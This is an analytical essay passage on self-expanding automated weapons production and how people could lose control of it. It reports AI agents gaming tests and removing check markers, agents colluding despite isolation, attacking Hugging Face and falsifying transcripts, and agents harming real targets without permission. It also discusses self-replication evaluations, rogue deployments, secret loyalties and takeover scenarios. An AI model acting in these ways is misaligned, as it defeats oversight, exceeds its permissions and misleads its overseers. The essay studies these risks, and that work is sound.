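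AI redesign counts as evolution when the software makes many variants, tests them and builds the next round from the best. It is better described as engineering when the software reads combat reports, finds that the enemy is jamming one radio frequency and switches to another. The same distinction applies to human engineers' work. Either kind of AI redesign would satisfy premise 3, though, because no human engineer decides on the change.

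Farmer and Belin described military use, from battlefield robots to satellite warfare, as a particularly frightening possibility. They hoped that governments would agree treaties before anyone built such weapons, because nuclear weapons had shown how hard it is to dismantle an existing arsenal. Governments might agree to dismantle self-reproducing war machines and find that they no longer could. Farmer and Belin wrote that an escalated war between artificial armies would "certainly" destroy the participants and leave behind machines that might be even more hostile than their makers.

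The point about acting early is good, and nuclear history supports it. The word "certainly" is much less well supported, because they didn't explain how such a war would unfold. Their example of weapons becoming an independent ecosystem, a ring of self-reproducing satellites around a planet, came from one of Lem's novels.

### Robots that have been through selection

Researchers have used selection to design robot bodies since at least the 1990s. In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (2000), Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack simulated a population of 200 machines made of bars, motors and artificial nerve cells. Their program scored each machine by how far it crawled, made random changes to the better ones and repeated this for hundreds of generations. A 3D printer then made some of the best machines in plastic, and people added the motors. The real robots crawled, but some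 covered much less ground than in the simulation because their limbs slipped.

Luzius Brodbeck, Simon Hauser and Fumiya Iida avoided this problem by building and testing every design as a real robot. In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (2015), they describe a robot arm that glued ready-made cubes, some with motors, into small walking machines. A camera recorded how fast each one moved, and software used the results to design the next generation. The arm built 500 machines over five experiments. On average across the experiments, the fastest machine in the final generation moved more than twice as fast as the fastest in the first.

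Selection improved the designs in both experiments, but people chose the goal and supplied the parts, and the winning robots did nothing to make their successors.

More recent systems generate better candidate designs than random mutation does. In 2025, Byungchul Kim, Tsun-Hsuan Wang and Daniela Rus at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used generative AI to reshape parts of a jumping robot, which then jumped 41 per cent higher than the version they had designed themselves. *Reconfigurable Legged Metamachines That Run on Autonomous Modular Legs* (Yu et al., 2025) describes a computer search for ways to join self-contained robotic legs into new bodies. Because each leg has its own motor, battery and computer, the bodies can keep moving after severe damage, which would be an advantage in a weapon.

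Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) comes closest to evolution by AI redesign. A language model proposes changes to computer code, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. One proposal simplified an arithmetic circuit for a forthcoming Google AI chip, the kind of hardware the system runs on. Engineers checked the change before accepting it, and people still set the goal and arranged for the chip's manufacture.

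Selection also rewards whatever the test measures, which may differ from what the designer wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2020) collects dozens of examples from researchers. In one, simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve fast movement became tall towers that fell over, because falling briefly gave them a high speed. In another, a program that was supposed to repair faulty sorting software made it return an empty list, which the test counted as correctly sorted. Similarly, a weapons system scored on the number of vehicles it destroyed might come to favour drones that hit parked lorries, since tanks are harder to find and destroy.

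### Whether locked designs would stay the same

Error-checking could prevent almost all random changes to design files. A factory can calculate a 256-bit number, or "fingerprint", from the whole contents of each file, store it, and refuse to use any file that doesn't match. A random error would have about one chance in 10^77 of getting past this check. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists unchangeable designs among the features that could make a self-copying system safe, along with restrictions on its movement, materials and control over itself.

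Freitas also mentions the "broadcast architecture", in which machines receive each instruction from outside instead of carrying a complete set. This prevents them from passing on a mutated set to their copies. But the army would have to keep the signal working, and an enemy would try to jam it.

Some errors could build up without changing any file, so the files would still match their fingerprints. A machine shop may check its new measuring gauges against old ones. If each generation of gauges adds a random error of a thousandth of a millimetre, the typical error after 100 generations will be ten times as large, because random errors accumulate with the square root of the number of steps. Parts would gradually stop fitting. The factory could prevent this by calibrating its gauges against something that doesn't wear, such as the wavelength of laser light. It would also need several independent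 checkers, since a machine whose only checker failed could pass on every later error.

These measures wouldn't stop an AI that has permission to edit the designs, because the lock only blocks unauthorised changes. When the AI saves a new version, the system gives the file a new fingerprint and sends perfect copies to every factory, so reliable copying would even help a bad design to spread.

A more promising safeguard is to let the AI edit the weapon but not the factory, the checking software or the tests that a new design must pass. In von Neumann's scheme, it could change only D, the part that plays no role in reproduction. But some new weapons need new machine tools, so the people running the factory would sometimes have to let the AI edit parts of the factory too.

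The tests might also fail to catch a bad change. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied faster than its parent. The programs still sped up, because selection had favoured mutants that detected the test environment and stopped copying there.

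An AI that can edit its own code may interfere with a test more directly. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues, describes a coding system that rewrote parts of its own software and raised its score on a set of programming problems from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate trial, the researchers asked it to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' check relied on, which they discovered by reading the record of its changes.

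Human approval of every new design would be a stronger barrier if the reviewers had time to understand each one. In a war like the one in Ukraine, an army that waited for careful review might send out weapons the enemy had already learned to jam. The faster the enemy adapts, the more reason commanders have to let the software approve its own changes.

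## How people could lose control of such a system

People can still control software that approves its own weapon designs as long as they can withhold the copper, electricity or mechanics it needs. Premise 4 is that they could lose the ability to correct or stop the system "at acceptable cost". That qualifier is needed because a government willing to bomb its own territory can stop almost any factory.

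### How people stop armies now

Armed forces need fuel, spare parts, workers and soldiers, so people can hold them back by cutting off supplies, striking or disobeying orders. Allied bombers began attacking Germany's synthetic fuel plants in the spring of 1944, and by September the plants' output of aviation fuel had fallen by about 97 per cent. German factories were building more fighters than ever, but the air force couldn't fuel them all. In May 1920 London dockers refused to load munitions for Poland's war against Soviet Russia onto the *Jolly George*, and the ship sailed without the weapons. In August 1991 the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed on its third day.

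Such refusals often fail. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other units carried out the order. A refusal works only if enough people join it and nobody can replace them. Even so, rulers have to allow for the possibility of a refusal. Workers who would never strike can still report that a plant is making the wrong thing.

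Self-sustaining production would remove the need for suppliers and workers but not for soldiers, so all these checks would disappear only if a military also used autonomous weapons. People could then lose control in at least four ways.

| Route | What goes wrong | Why people can't easily stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A stop order fails or never arrives | The system replaces whatever it loses |
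| Misdirected AI | The AI that directs production pursues aims its makers did not intend | It has its own industry and doesn't need people |
| Small group | A few people keep control of production and weapons | They don't need anyone else's cooperation |
| Competitive automation | Firms and states each automate to keep up with the others | Nobody has authority over the whole, and anyone who stops alone falls behind |

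Even if machines owned by a small group or by competing firms do exactly what their owners want, everyone else has lost control.

### When a stop order fails

Armies have good reasons to build systems that can carry on without orders from their leaders. The Soviet Union built one called Perimeter, which would let officers in a protected bunker order nuclear retaliation if their leaders were dead or out of contact. A self-sustaining arsenal would have a similar purpose, because it would be most valuable after an enemy had destroyed the capital and cut communications. Its designers would have to make it reject false stop orders, since an enemy would send some. But each check makes the system more likely to reject a genuine order, for instance because the only officers who knew the codes have died.

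A faulty system can be hard to stop even when it does not resist. On 1 August 2012, software at the American trading firm Knight Capital began sending unwanted orders to the stock market. The staff had full access to the firm's computers, but they took about 45 minutes to stop the orders, and one attempted fix made the problem worse. The firm lost more than $460 million.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by AI researcher Andrew Critch and mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, describes ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone. One is a similar scenario set in a war between states. Automated mines, factories and farms make countries more self-sufficient, so they trade less and have less to lose from fighting. AI comes to control fleets of tens of millions of drones. Leaders who want to look tough write their "red lines" into the drones' software,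 and one violation sets off a counterattack that crosses another line. Any leader who tries to undo this looks weak, and the machines keep fighting as people die.

The software in that scenario follows the rules that the leaders gave it, so nothing malfunctions. Critch and Tsimerman say that reversing the process would be difficult in practice as well as politically, but they don't explain why. Possible reasons are that a stop order fails or that each side's drones have already destroyed the other side's command posts.

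Closure creates a serious difficulty for the malfunction route, because a runaway system needs all its parts to run away together. Suppose it has 50 kinds of plant, all of them necessary, with four sites of each kind, and a stop order fails at one site in a hundred. The chain can continue only if at least one site of every kind misses the order. If the failures were independent, the chance of this would be

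(1 − 0.99⁴)⁵⁰

which is less than one in 10⁷⁰. A drone plant that missed the order would keep working until it ran out of chips, and then stop.

But the failures might well not be independent. If all 200 sites run the same software and it rejects the order to stop, they all keep operating. The danger therefore comes mainly from a single shared fault. Engineers can reduce it by giving different kinds of plant different control systems, though this would cost more and make the plants harder to connect to each other.

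The danger from a surviving remnant depends on whether it can grow. If one complete production chain in a hundred survived and could only replace its own losses, it would remain at one per cent of the system's original capacity. If it doubled every year, it would restore full capacity in less than seven years. If it doubled every three years, it would need about 20, which would give people plenty of time to find and destroy its large, hot, noisy industrial sites. The sites would be much harder to destroy if the weapons they made were guarding them.

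### An AI that would need its own industry

An AI system today depends on people to supply its electricity, replace its failed chips and guard its data centre. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online essay, argues that an AI hostile to people would have to build robotic industry before it could do without them. Until then it would rely on a few data centres, which people could bomb, sabotage or disconnect.

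The essay describes a scenario in which an AI takes power in one country with human helpers, rules through human puppets and has robots build more robots there before it attacks the rest of the world. This AI isn't vastly more intelligent than people and has no molecular-scale manufacturing. Humanoid robots would run the existing machinery, and chip plants would be the main difficulty. The country would be most vulnerable during the build-up, because other governments might notice the construction and attack.

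The essay's estimate of about a year for the build-up looks much too short. The essay also says the robotic industry would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy. A country with a tenth of the world's output would need more than three doublings to get there, and Binder expected the first doubling alone to take several years, starting from today's industry. A slower build-up gives other countries more time to notice it.

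The industry that an AI would need to produce its own weapons doesn't exist in 2026, which is reassuring. But if a government built self-sustaining weapons production for its own purposes, it would do the slowest and most conspicuous part of the work for the AI. It would pay for the factories, defend them against foreign attack and explain them to its neighbours as a normal military programme. An AI that later gained control of the system wouldn't have to build anything in secret.

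Critch and Tsimerman's scenario of an AI takeover has the same order of events as the essay. Two AI systems announce that they have taken over the internet and many of the world's robots. A minority of people side with them, and together they win a world war. The AIs then quietly build enough robots to run an economy without people. Nobody notices, because the surviving humans no longer have the power to investigate, and the AIs finally exterminate them. In both stories the AI needs human allies, who could refuse to help, until it has its own industry, but a finished self-sustaining arsenal would remove that need.

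An AI's need for industry protects people less than it seems to. The essay concedes that an AI without robots could still kill everyone if it didn't mind being destroyed too, or could rule people and make them do the work. So the argument applies only to an AI that wants a world without people and wants to survive in it.

The AI in charge of a factory might not have aims of this kind. Software that schedules furnaces may do nothing else, and owners could sensibly divide the work among many limited programs. Dividing it this way gets harder as the system has to cope with more surprises. A system that maintains itself for years in wartime would have to diagnose unfamiliar faults, find substitutes for missing materials and decide which plants to save. To do all this, an AI needs considerable freedom to choose how to reach its goals, and the 2026 incidents described below show how agents have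 used such freedom.

### A small group that needs nobody else

Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and people plotting a coup need enough of them to take part or stand aside. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could end this dependence. Leaders could replace people in the armed forces and government with AI systems loyal only to themselves. An AI developer could give a system a secret loyalty that persists after the government adopts it. Or a few people could have sole access to AI good enough at planning, hacking or weapons design to help them take over.

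Automated production would probably matter less for seizing power than for keeping it. A coup takes hours or days, and the weapons for it already exist. But over the following years, the new rulers would need spare parts, ammunition and replacements for lost drones. If these came from ordinary factories, workers could strike and foreign suppliers could impose an embargo. Rulers with self-sustaining production could ignore both, so their opponents would have to use force or wait for the rulers to fall out with each other.

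The main weakness of this route is that the group can't start out self-sufficient. Thousands of engineers, builders, miners and officials would have to create the system first, and some of them could refuse, leak the plans or insist on limits. A secret loyalty built into the software would avoid much of this resistance, because many of these people wouldn't know what they were helping to build. A government could also complete the project with honest intentions and leave it to a successor with worse ones. People would therefore have to use their power to refuse before the system was finished, when its dangers would still look hypothetical.

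In an online discussion of the coup report, one reader argued that this kind of coup would also make it easier for an AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the takeover, and they couldn't easily use other people to control it. This seems right, because a leader who dismisses the army for fear that it might disobey also loses the people who could have switched off the machines.

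### Robotics companies against governments

Critch and Tsimerman also imagine a war in which the small groups are companies, and competition between them makes matters worse. In their timeline, AI companies automate most of their own research in 2025. Humanoid robots can do almost any human job by 2027, and by 2029 private robot fleets mine and manufacture enough to keep building more robots.

Governments feel threatened, but legislatures split along party lines and pass no laws. More authoritarian countries effectively nationalise their robotics industries, so companies elsewhere ask for permission to defend their home countries, but don't get it. Employees of these companies begin to see their employer as their real protector. Those who still trust the government resign, which leaves a workforce more hostile to it. The companies also build many more robots than their customers want.

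Then a foreign government's spy drones enter one company's site. The company shoots them down and, without permission, attacks drone facilities abroad. When its own government sends in the police, the executives fear for their lives and launch a secret cyberattack on that government. The government traces the attack and responds with military force. Companies elsewhere take this as a warning, and fighting breaks out between many of them and their governments. Eventually one company releases lethal diseases, hoping to trade its vaccine for its safety, but the bargaining fails and most people die.

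The timeline, which had most AI research automated in 2025, has already slipped. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did the main part of the work on 26 per cent of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, according to Inc. Russia's report on a November 2026 letter from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) to the prime minister. That share was up from less than 1 per cent in February but still well short of most research. Robots are even further behind.

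Self-sufficiency matters less in this story than one might expect. Its main effect is that a government can no longer force the company to comply by cutting off parts, fuel or bank credit, which leaves ministers with only police and soldiers. But the company's mines and factories are still on some country's territory, where an army can occupy them. The company also still depends on its employees, so it matters a great deal who resigns and who stays. Diseases cause nearly all the deaths, and a company with ordinary suppliers could have released them too.

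The more convincing part of the scenario is that no one stops the expansion. Each company has a reason to keep expanding while its competitors do, and each government has a reason to tolerate this while other governments use robots to become stronger. Companies end up with private armies without anyone having decided that they should. A legislature that might have set limits for one company in 2027 faces an entire armed industry in 2029.

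### Automation that nobody can halt

People could lose control through competition even without a war between companies and governments. Critch and Tsimerman describe a peaceful scenario in which robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all work and come to outnumber people as consumers and voters. Solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable. People protest, but they have little money and few votes, and most of them starve even though nobody set out to kill them.

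That scenario involves the whole economy and depends on robots getting the vote, which a legislature could refuse them. A military version requires fewer conditions. Suppose ten countries each automate their arms industries, and all rely on the same mines, chip plants and control software, which also supply hospitals and power stations. A defence minister may then be unable to stop the weapons without also cutting off the hospitals, while rival states keep producing weapons.

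An interdependent system should be easier to stop in one respect, because any supplier of a necessary part can halt production by withholding it. If one country made all the bearings, it could stop production in all the others. Governments can also shut down large parts of an economy at short notice, as many did within a few weeks in the spring of 2020. People could therefore probably still halt such a system, but nobody would want to be the one to do it.

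During the shutdowns of March 2020, though, the Pentagon classed the American defence industry as critical infrastructure and told its contractors to keep working. Governments are less willing to interrupt arms production than any other part of the economy, and a supplier that could halt a rival's weapons production may prefer to threaten to do so rather than actually do it.

### What AI agents did in 2026

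There are no fully automated weapons plants in which to study how control might fail, but there is now evidence about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. This evidence is most relevant to the misdirected AI, since a self-sustaining factory would probably use such agents to plan its work and handle faults.

AISI tests whether AI models have the skills to copy themselves to other computers without help. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 such tasks, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best on the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. The tasks are simplified, and AISI thought the models of that time were unlikely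 to succeed in real conditions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could copy itself in practice, or would try to.

The later stages have since become less of an obstacle. Mint's *AI Models May No Longer Need Data Centres To Self-Replicate* summarises 2026 Anthropic research in which stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests.

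For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied what agents could do inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it highly robust against efforts to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without public notice, so a company with worse results might be missing from the report.

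That July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR thought they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

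Several of METR's findings are reasons for concern about putting agents in charge of a factory. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. METR acknowledges that a small part of the agents' activity was missing from its data, and that the rest was so extensive that investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

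In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot". A second incident followed within weeks. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test. Its *Incident Report* says that agents had acted against real people and organisations, without permission, in 10 of 122 runs. The agents had open internet access and fewer safety filters than usual because the test was meant to show what they could do. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

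In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation with one of the models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were only simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. A model's correct answer to a safety question is therefore weak evidence of what it will do during a task.

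These incidents are better evidence about supervising agents than about runaway factories. Because agents are software, a company can start a thousand copies of one in minutes, whereas NASA's lunar factory would have needed a year and a lot of rock to copy itself once. The agents in both incidents also ran on computers that other people owned and powered. The Hugging Face attack wound down once many of the agents' runs had ended, although METR doesn't know why so many ended when they did. A factory with its own power station and a store of parts wouldn't stop so easily.

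The agents in METR's account were trying to get a passing score, and there was also no sign that they sought power or meant people harm. The nearest equivalent in a weapons plant would be an agent that is told to build 1,000 drones with enough copper for 600, and falsifies the inspection records or takes copper from a hospital's supplier. Failures of this kind are much more likely than a robot uprising. They could still be dangerous if nobody noticed them for months, and a plant without workers has fewer people to notice.

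### Safeguards and what they cost an army

Designers could keep people in control by making the system depend on them. Technicians might have to install a certain part by hand, or officials might have to renew each plant's permission to operate. If each permission lasted 30 days, a system that doubled every year could grow by only about 6 per cent after renewals stopped. But an enemy who blocked renewals for a month would shut down the whole arms industry. A one-year permission would be much safer against jamming, but a runaway system could double in size before the permission expired.

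This safeguard restrains a would-be dictator only if the system needs hundreds or thousands of people who could refuse, because a small group could supply five technicians itself. Needing that many people brings back the labour shortages and vulnerable workforce that the military wanted to avoid. Approval is also of little use if the people giving it can't check what they approve. AISI warned the prime minister in a letter that companies would have to leave supervision to other AI systems if AI did more work than people could review. Inc. Russia reports that AISI had no reliable evidence that existing safeguards would keep more powerful systems under control.

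Withholding components is harder to get round, because a machine can't use persuasion to make up for a missing part. The owners could make sure that a factory never becomes able to produce the last 1 per cent of its own mass. Stockpiling the missing parts would weaken this safeguard. If the army stores ten tonnes of them as insurance against a blockade, a 100-tonne factory could make ten more factories after its owners had lost control.

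A part that expires would be a better safeguard than one that can be stockpiled. Modern nuclear warheads use tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by about 5.5 per cent a year, so their owners have to replace it regularly. A factory could depend on a chemical that spoils or on electronic keys that expire. Its stock would run down even if nobody used it, but this would also make the army less able to withstand a long siege, which is the only strong military reason to want a self-sufficient factory.

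Governments could also have one body run the factories and another hold the codes the weapons need to work. This is the most useful safeguard against a small group, which would have to capture both bodies. Davidson and colleagues recommend similar precautions for military AI in general, including buying it from several suppliers and ensuring that no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup. The separation would do little to stop a misdirected AI if copies of one model worked for both bodies. In the Hugging Face attack, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart cooperated for days.

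Controls on weapons can delay their use, so armed forces tend to resist them. The United States at first kept its nuclear weapons in the custody of a civilian agency, but the armed forces gradually took them over because they wanted the weapons ready for use. Later the government fitted locks that required a code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would slow a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Commanders of an automated arsenal would also be tempted to bypass controls that slowed them down, and could do so by changing a line of software.

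Physical shutdown works even when the software fails. A plant could draw all its electricity through one cable with a switch outside the fence, or have demolition charges under its transformers. The switch has to be out of reach of the weapons the plant makes, and somebody other than the plant's commander should control it. If every site shared a power source, one action could also stop them all during a malfunction.

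An enemy would look for that switch. American missiles carry destruct charges in test flights so that a safety officer can blow them up if they go off course, but operational missiles don't. Opponents of adding the charges to operational missiles have argued that an enemy might learn the signal that sets them off. An army that built a self-sustaining arsenal to survive bombing would probably object to the single power cable because an enemy could cut it, and would want each site to have its own reactor.

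## Whether rivals would be driven to build it and strike first

Armies resist shut-off switches and similar safeguards mainly because an enemy might exploit them. According to Premise 5, fear of an enemy would also lead a government to build the system despite seeing the danger, because a rival might build it first.

The central argument for this premise comes from *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud concluded that several rival states couldn't keep a stable armed peace if they could make weapons by molecular manufacturing, with the tiny self-copying machines that Drexler called assemblers. He extended the claim to "any military production system fully automated by advanced artificial intelligence".

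### Gubrud's argument

The argument has five parts.

1. Automated production opens a gap between the arsenal a state has and the one it could have. Most countries have enough raw material for an arsenal many times larger than any in history. The main limit is people, who are expensive, get tired and sometimes refuse, and automation removes it.
2. The gap won't last. States build up cautiously at first, their rivals notice and respond, and a state that holds back has to trust the others to do the same.
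3. An early start pays. Assemblers might copy themselves every fifteen minutes, and each generation a state lost would leave it with about half as many weapons as its rival.
4. Large forces in close contact reward the side that shoots first, especially at sea and in space, where no border separates them.
5. Trade declines as countries make what they need at home, so governments lose a reason to stay on good terms. They also have more to quarrel over, because the new machinery could exploit the oceans, Antarctica and space.

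IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* makes the same point about trade, and Treder and Phoenix's *Small Machines, Big Choices* also warns of a fast arms race that ends in global war. But molecular manufacturing doesn't exist yet. Kosal wrote in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that the suggestion of a new class of weapons that would alter the geopolitical landscape "remains to be realized".

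The extension to AI therefore matters more now than the original case. Gubrud says that a fully automated production system is by definition potentially self-replicating, though one made of ordinary machinery would probably copy itself much more slowly. But an unattended shell plant can't make a second shell plant, so the argument applies only to systems that also build their own machinery, which is step 4 on the working scale. The slower copying weakens the third part of the argument most.

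### Racing and attacking are different problems

Gubrud takes two terms from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if a state can gain a significant advantage by surging ahead, and a crisis is unstable if a state can gain one by moving first, for instance by attacking. Strategic stability requires both kinds, but either can exist without the other. The United States and the Soviet Union raced for decades, yet neither could expect to gain from attacking, because the other could always retaliate. In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within hours. The attack succeeded because the planes were parked in the open, and Israel hadn't needed to outbuild Egypt first.

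A simple model of battle shows both incentives. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed it during the First World War. If every weapon can fire at any enemy weapon, and all are equally good, a force of A weapons beats a smaller force of B and keeps

survivors = √(A² − B²)

A side with a two-to-one lead wins with 87 per cent of its force intact, which is the reward for winning the race. If each side has 1,000 drones and one destroys 300 of the other's by surprise, the attacker wins with about 714 left, whereas an open fight would have worn both sides down to nothing. Equal numbers therefore don't make a first strike less tempting, and may make it more tempting, because surprise decides the outcome.

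### What a late start costs

Suppose two countries have equal factories that grow at the same rate, but one country starts expanding later. The leader's advantage in capacity is

ratio = 2^(delay / doubling time)

| Doubling time | Advantage after a one-month delay | Advantage after a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 20 to 1 | Resources run out first |
| 6 months | 1.12 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 1 year | 1.06 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
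| 3 years | 1.02 to 1 | 1.26 to 1 |

A state that starts one doubling time after its rival always falls behind by two to one, but the time governments take to notice a build-up and argue about it doesn't depend much on how fast the factories grow. With Gubrud's fifteen-minute assemblers, a cabinet that met for an hour would fall behind by sixteen to one. If the factories doubled every year, as Binder calculated for an automated economy, a month of argument would put the rival 6 per cent ahead. Growth at that rate is still a reason not to wait for years, but it doesn't justify starting a build-up overnight.

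The late starter also has to decide when to stop expanding its factory and start making weapons. Suppose both factories double in capacity every year and country B starts a year after country A. After four years, A has 16 times its original capacity and switches to making weapons, while B has only 8 times its original capacity. B can switch too, or it can expand for one more year. The stocks below are multiples of what the original factory cost.

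| End of year | A's weapons | B's weapons if it switches at once | B's weapons if it expands for another year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| 7 | 33 | 17 | 22 |
| 9 | 55 | 28 | 44 |

If B switches at once, it stays at half A's strength indefinitely. If it waits, it nearly catches up, but it spends the fifth year with no new weapons while A's stock grows. A would have its best chance to attack in that year, and B's older forces would have to hold A off.

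B can catch up here only because A stopped expanding. If A continued, B would have to grow faster, perhaps by copying A's technology. If B doubled every ten months and A every twelve, B would need five years to close a gap of one doubling. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) treats copying as the main obstacle to permanent economic dominance, since foreign buyers can take apart the robots they are sold. A reader's comment on the paper replies that spies and engineers work at ordinary human speed, so copying wouldn't keep up with an economy growing a hundred times faster than normal. The reply is convincing for that economy but much less so for a factory that doubles once a year.

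A lead could also widen by itself. If both countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays constant. But Forethought also considers growth that speeds up as output rises:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the starting output and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. If one country starts with twice the other's output and doubles it in ten years, it will have three times the other's output by year ten and five times by year fifteen. This version assumes no trade and no copying, and the essay describes its conclusions as tentative.

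Ordinary industry gives a late starter more time to respond. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes between when robots begin to multiply themselves and when, later, their output rivals that of conventional manufacturing. If A's new factory starts at 1 per cent of the size of B's existing arms industry and doubles every year, it needs more than six and a half years to match that industry. Until then, B can respond with the factories and workers it already has.

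The number of industrial robots is also growing slowly. According to *The Agentic Economy* (2026), companies installed 542,076 of them in 2024 and had about 4.7 million in operation. If annual installations stayed at that proportion of the total, the number in operation would take roughly six years to double, even if none wore out.

Real rivals would also start with unequal industrial capacity. Vision of Humanity reports that Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 and American ones 32,200, so the American figure would have to double more than three times to match. Robots in car plants aren't weapons capacity, but the gap helps explain why Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, thinks much depends on whether the United States and Europe can reverse the decline of their defence and industrial sectors. A country that far behind would gain little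 by starting a month earlier.

### Whether shooting first would pay

Gubrud describes a late-stage arms race in which small machines from both sides fill the oceans and near-Earth space, mixed together. An attacker can order all of its machines to fire at the same instant. The victim's warning can't travel faster than light, so most of its machines are under attack before the warning reaches them. As the forces grow, the distance between opposing machines shrinks, and so does the time the victim has to react.

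Building more machines puts the two sides' weapons closer together, but this shortens reaction times only slowly. In a given volume of sea or space, the average distance between machines falls with the cube root of their number, so it takes eight times as many to halve it. To cut the reaction time from ten minutes to one second by numbers alone, both sides would need over 200 million times as many machines, or about 28 doublings. Commanders who wanted their weapons that close could instead send them to follow the enemy's. The temptation to strike first therefore depends more on where the weapons are and how fast they act than on how quickly factories make them.

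The risk of an accidental war could appear long before self-expanding production does. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) describe two swarms facing each other in a political crisis. Software has a fraction of a second to decide whether the other side is attacking, and could start a war by mistaking a flash of sunlight for a rocket flame. They compare this with two booksellers' pricing programs, which in 2011 reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million on Amazon. A seller eventually noticed. People also caught several false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War, but they had at least ten minutes to check.

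Altmann and Sauer think swarms would also encourage deliberate attacks, because they are cheap, hard to defend against and risk none of the attacker's soldiers. They concede that states don't necessarily use cheap weapons more often, and that the danger of automatic escalation doesn't arise when only one side has swarms. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, put more weight on the reduced risk to soldiers. They argue that leaders who expect to lose few soldiers will start more wars against weak countries and more small clashes with strong ones, and that some of the clashes will escalate. Automated production would add to the incentive to attack by making lost weapons cheap to replace.

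Losing machines instead of people can also calm a crisis. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said that killing an estimated 150 people wasn't proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. This is only one case, but it shows that such losses don't always lead to escalation.

Mass-produced interceptors could reduce the temptation to attack. But in Lanchester's model, a force's strength rises with the square of its numbers and only in proportion to the quality of its weapons, so a defender with half as many weapons would need each one to be four times as effective to match the attacker. Dug-in defenders sometimes manage that on land, although machines in open water or in orbit have no comparable cover.

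### Nuclear deterrence

Between nuclear powers, a huge lead in drones may not be worth much. A state with a thousand times as many drones as its rival would still lose its cities if the rival launched its nuclear missiles. Gubrud accepted much of this. He expected nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until the new technology was very refined, and doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal even then. But he was less sure that commanders would stay calm while vast forces faced each other at sea, or that they could keep a war there from spreading.

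He also thought that production on this scale might weaken nuclear deterrence. A state could dig shelters for its whole population and build almost any number of interceptors. Its rival could answer with more warheads, perhaps millions.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a similar argument that doesn't depend on molecular machines. If stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, the attacker has the advantage, but that reverses if AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the rival's costs stay the same. The leader could then afford thousands of interceptors in orbit, as well as radar satellites and underwater drones to find the rival's submarines. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics.

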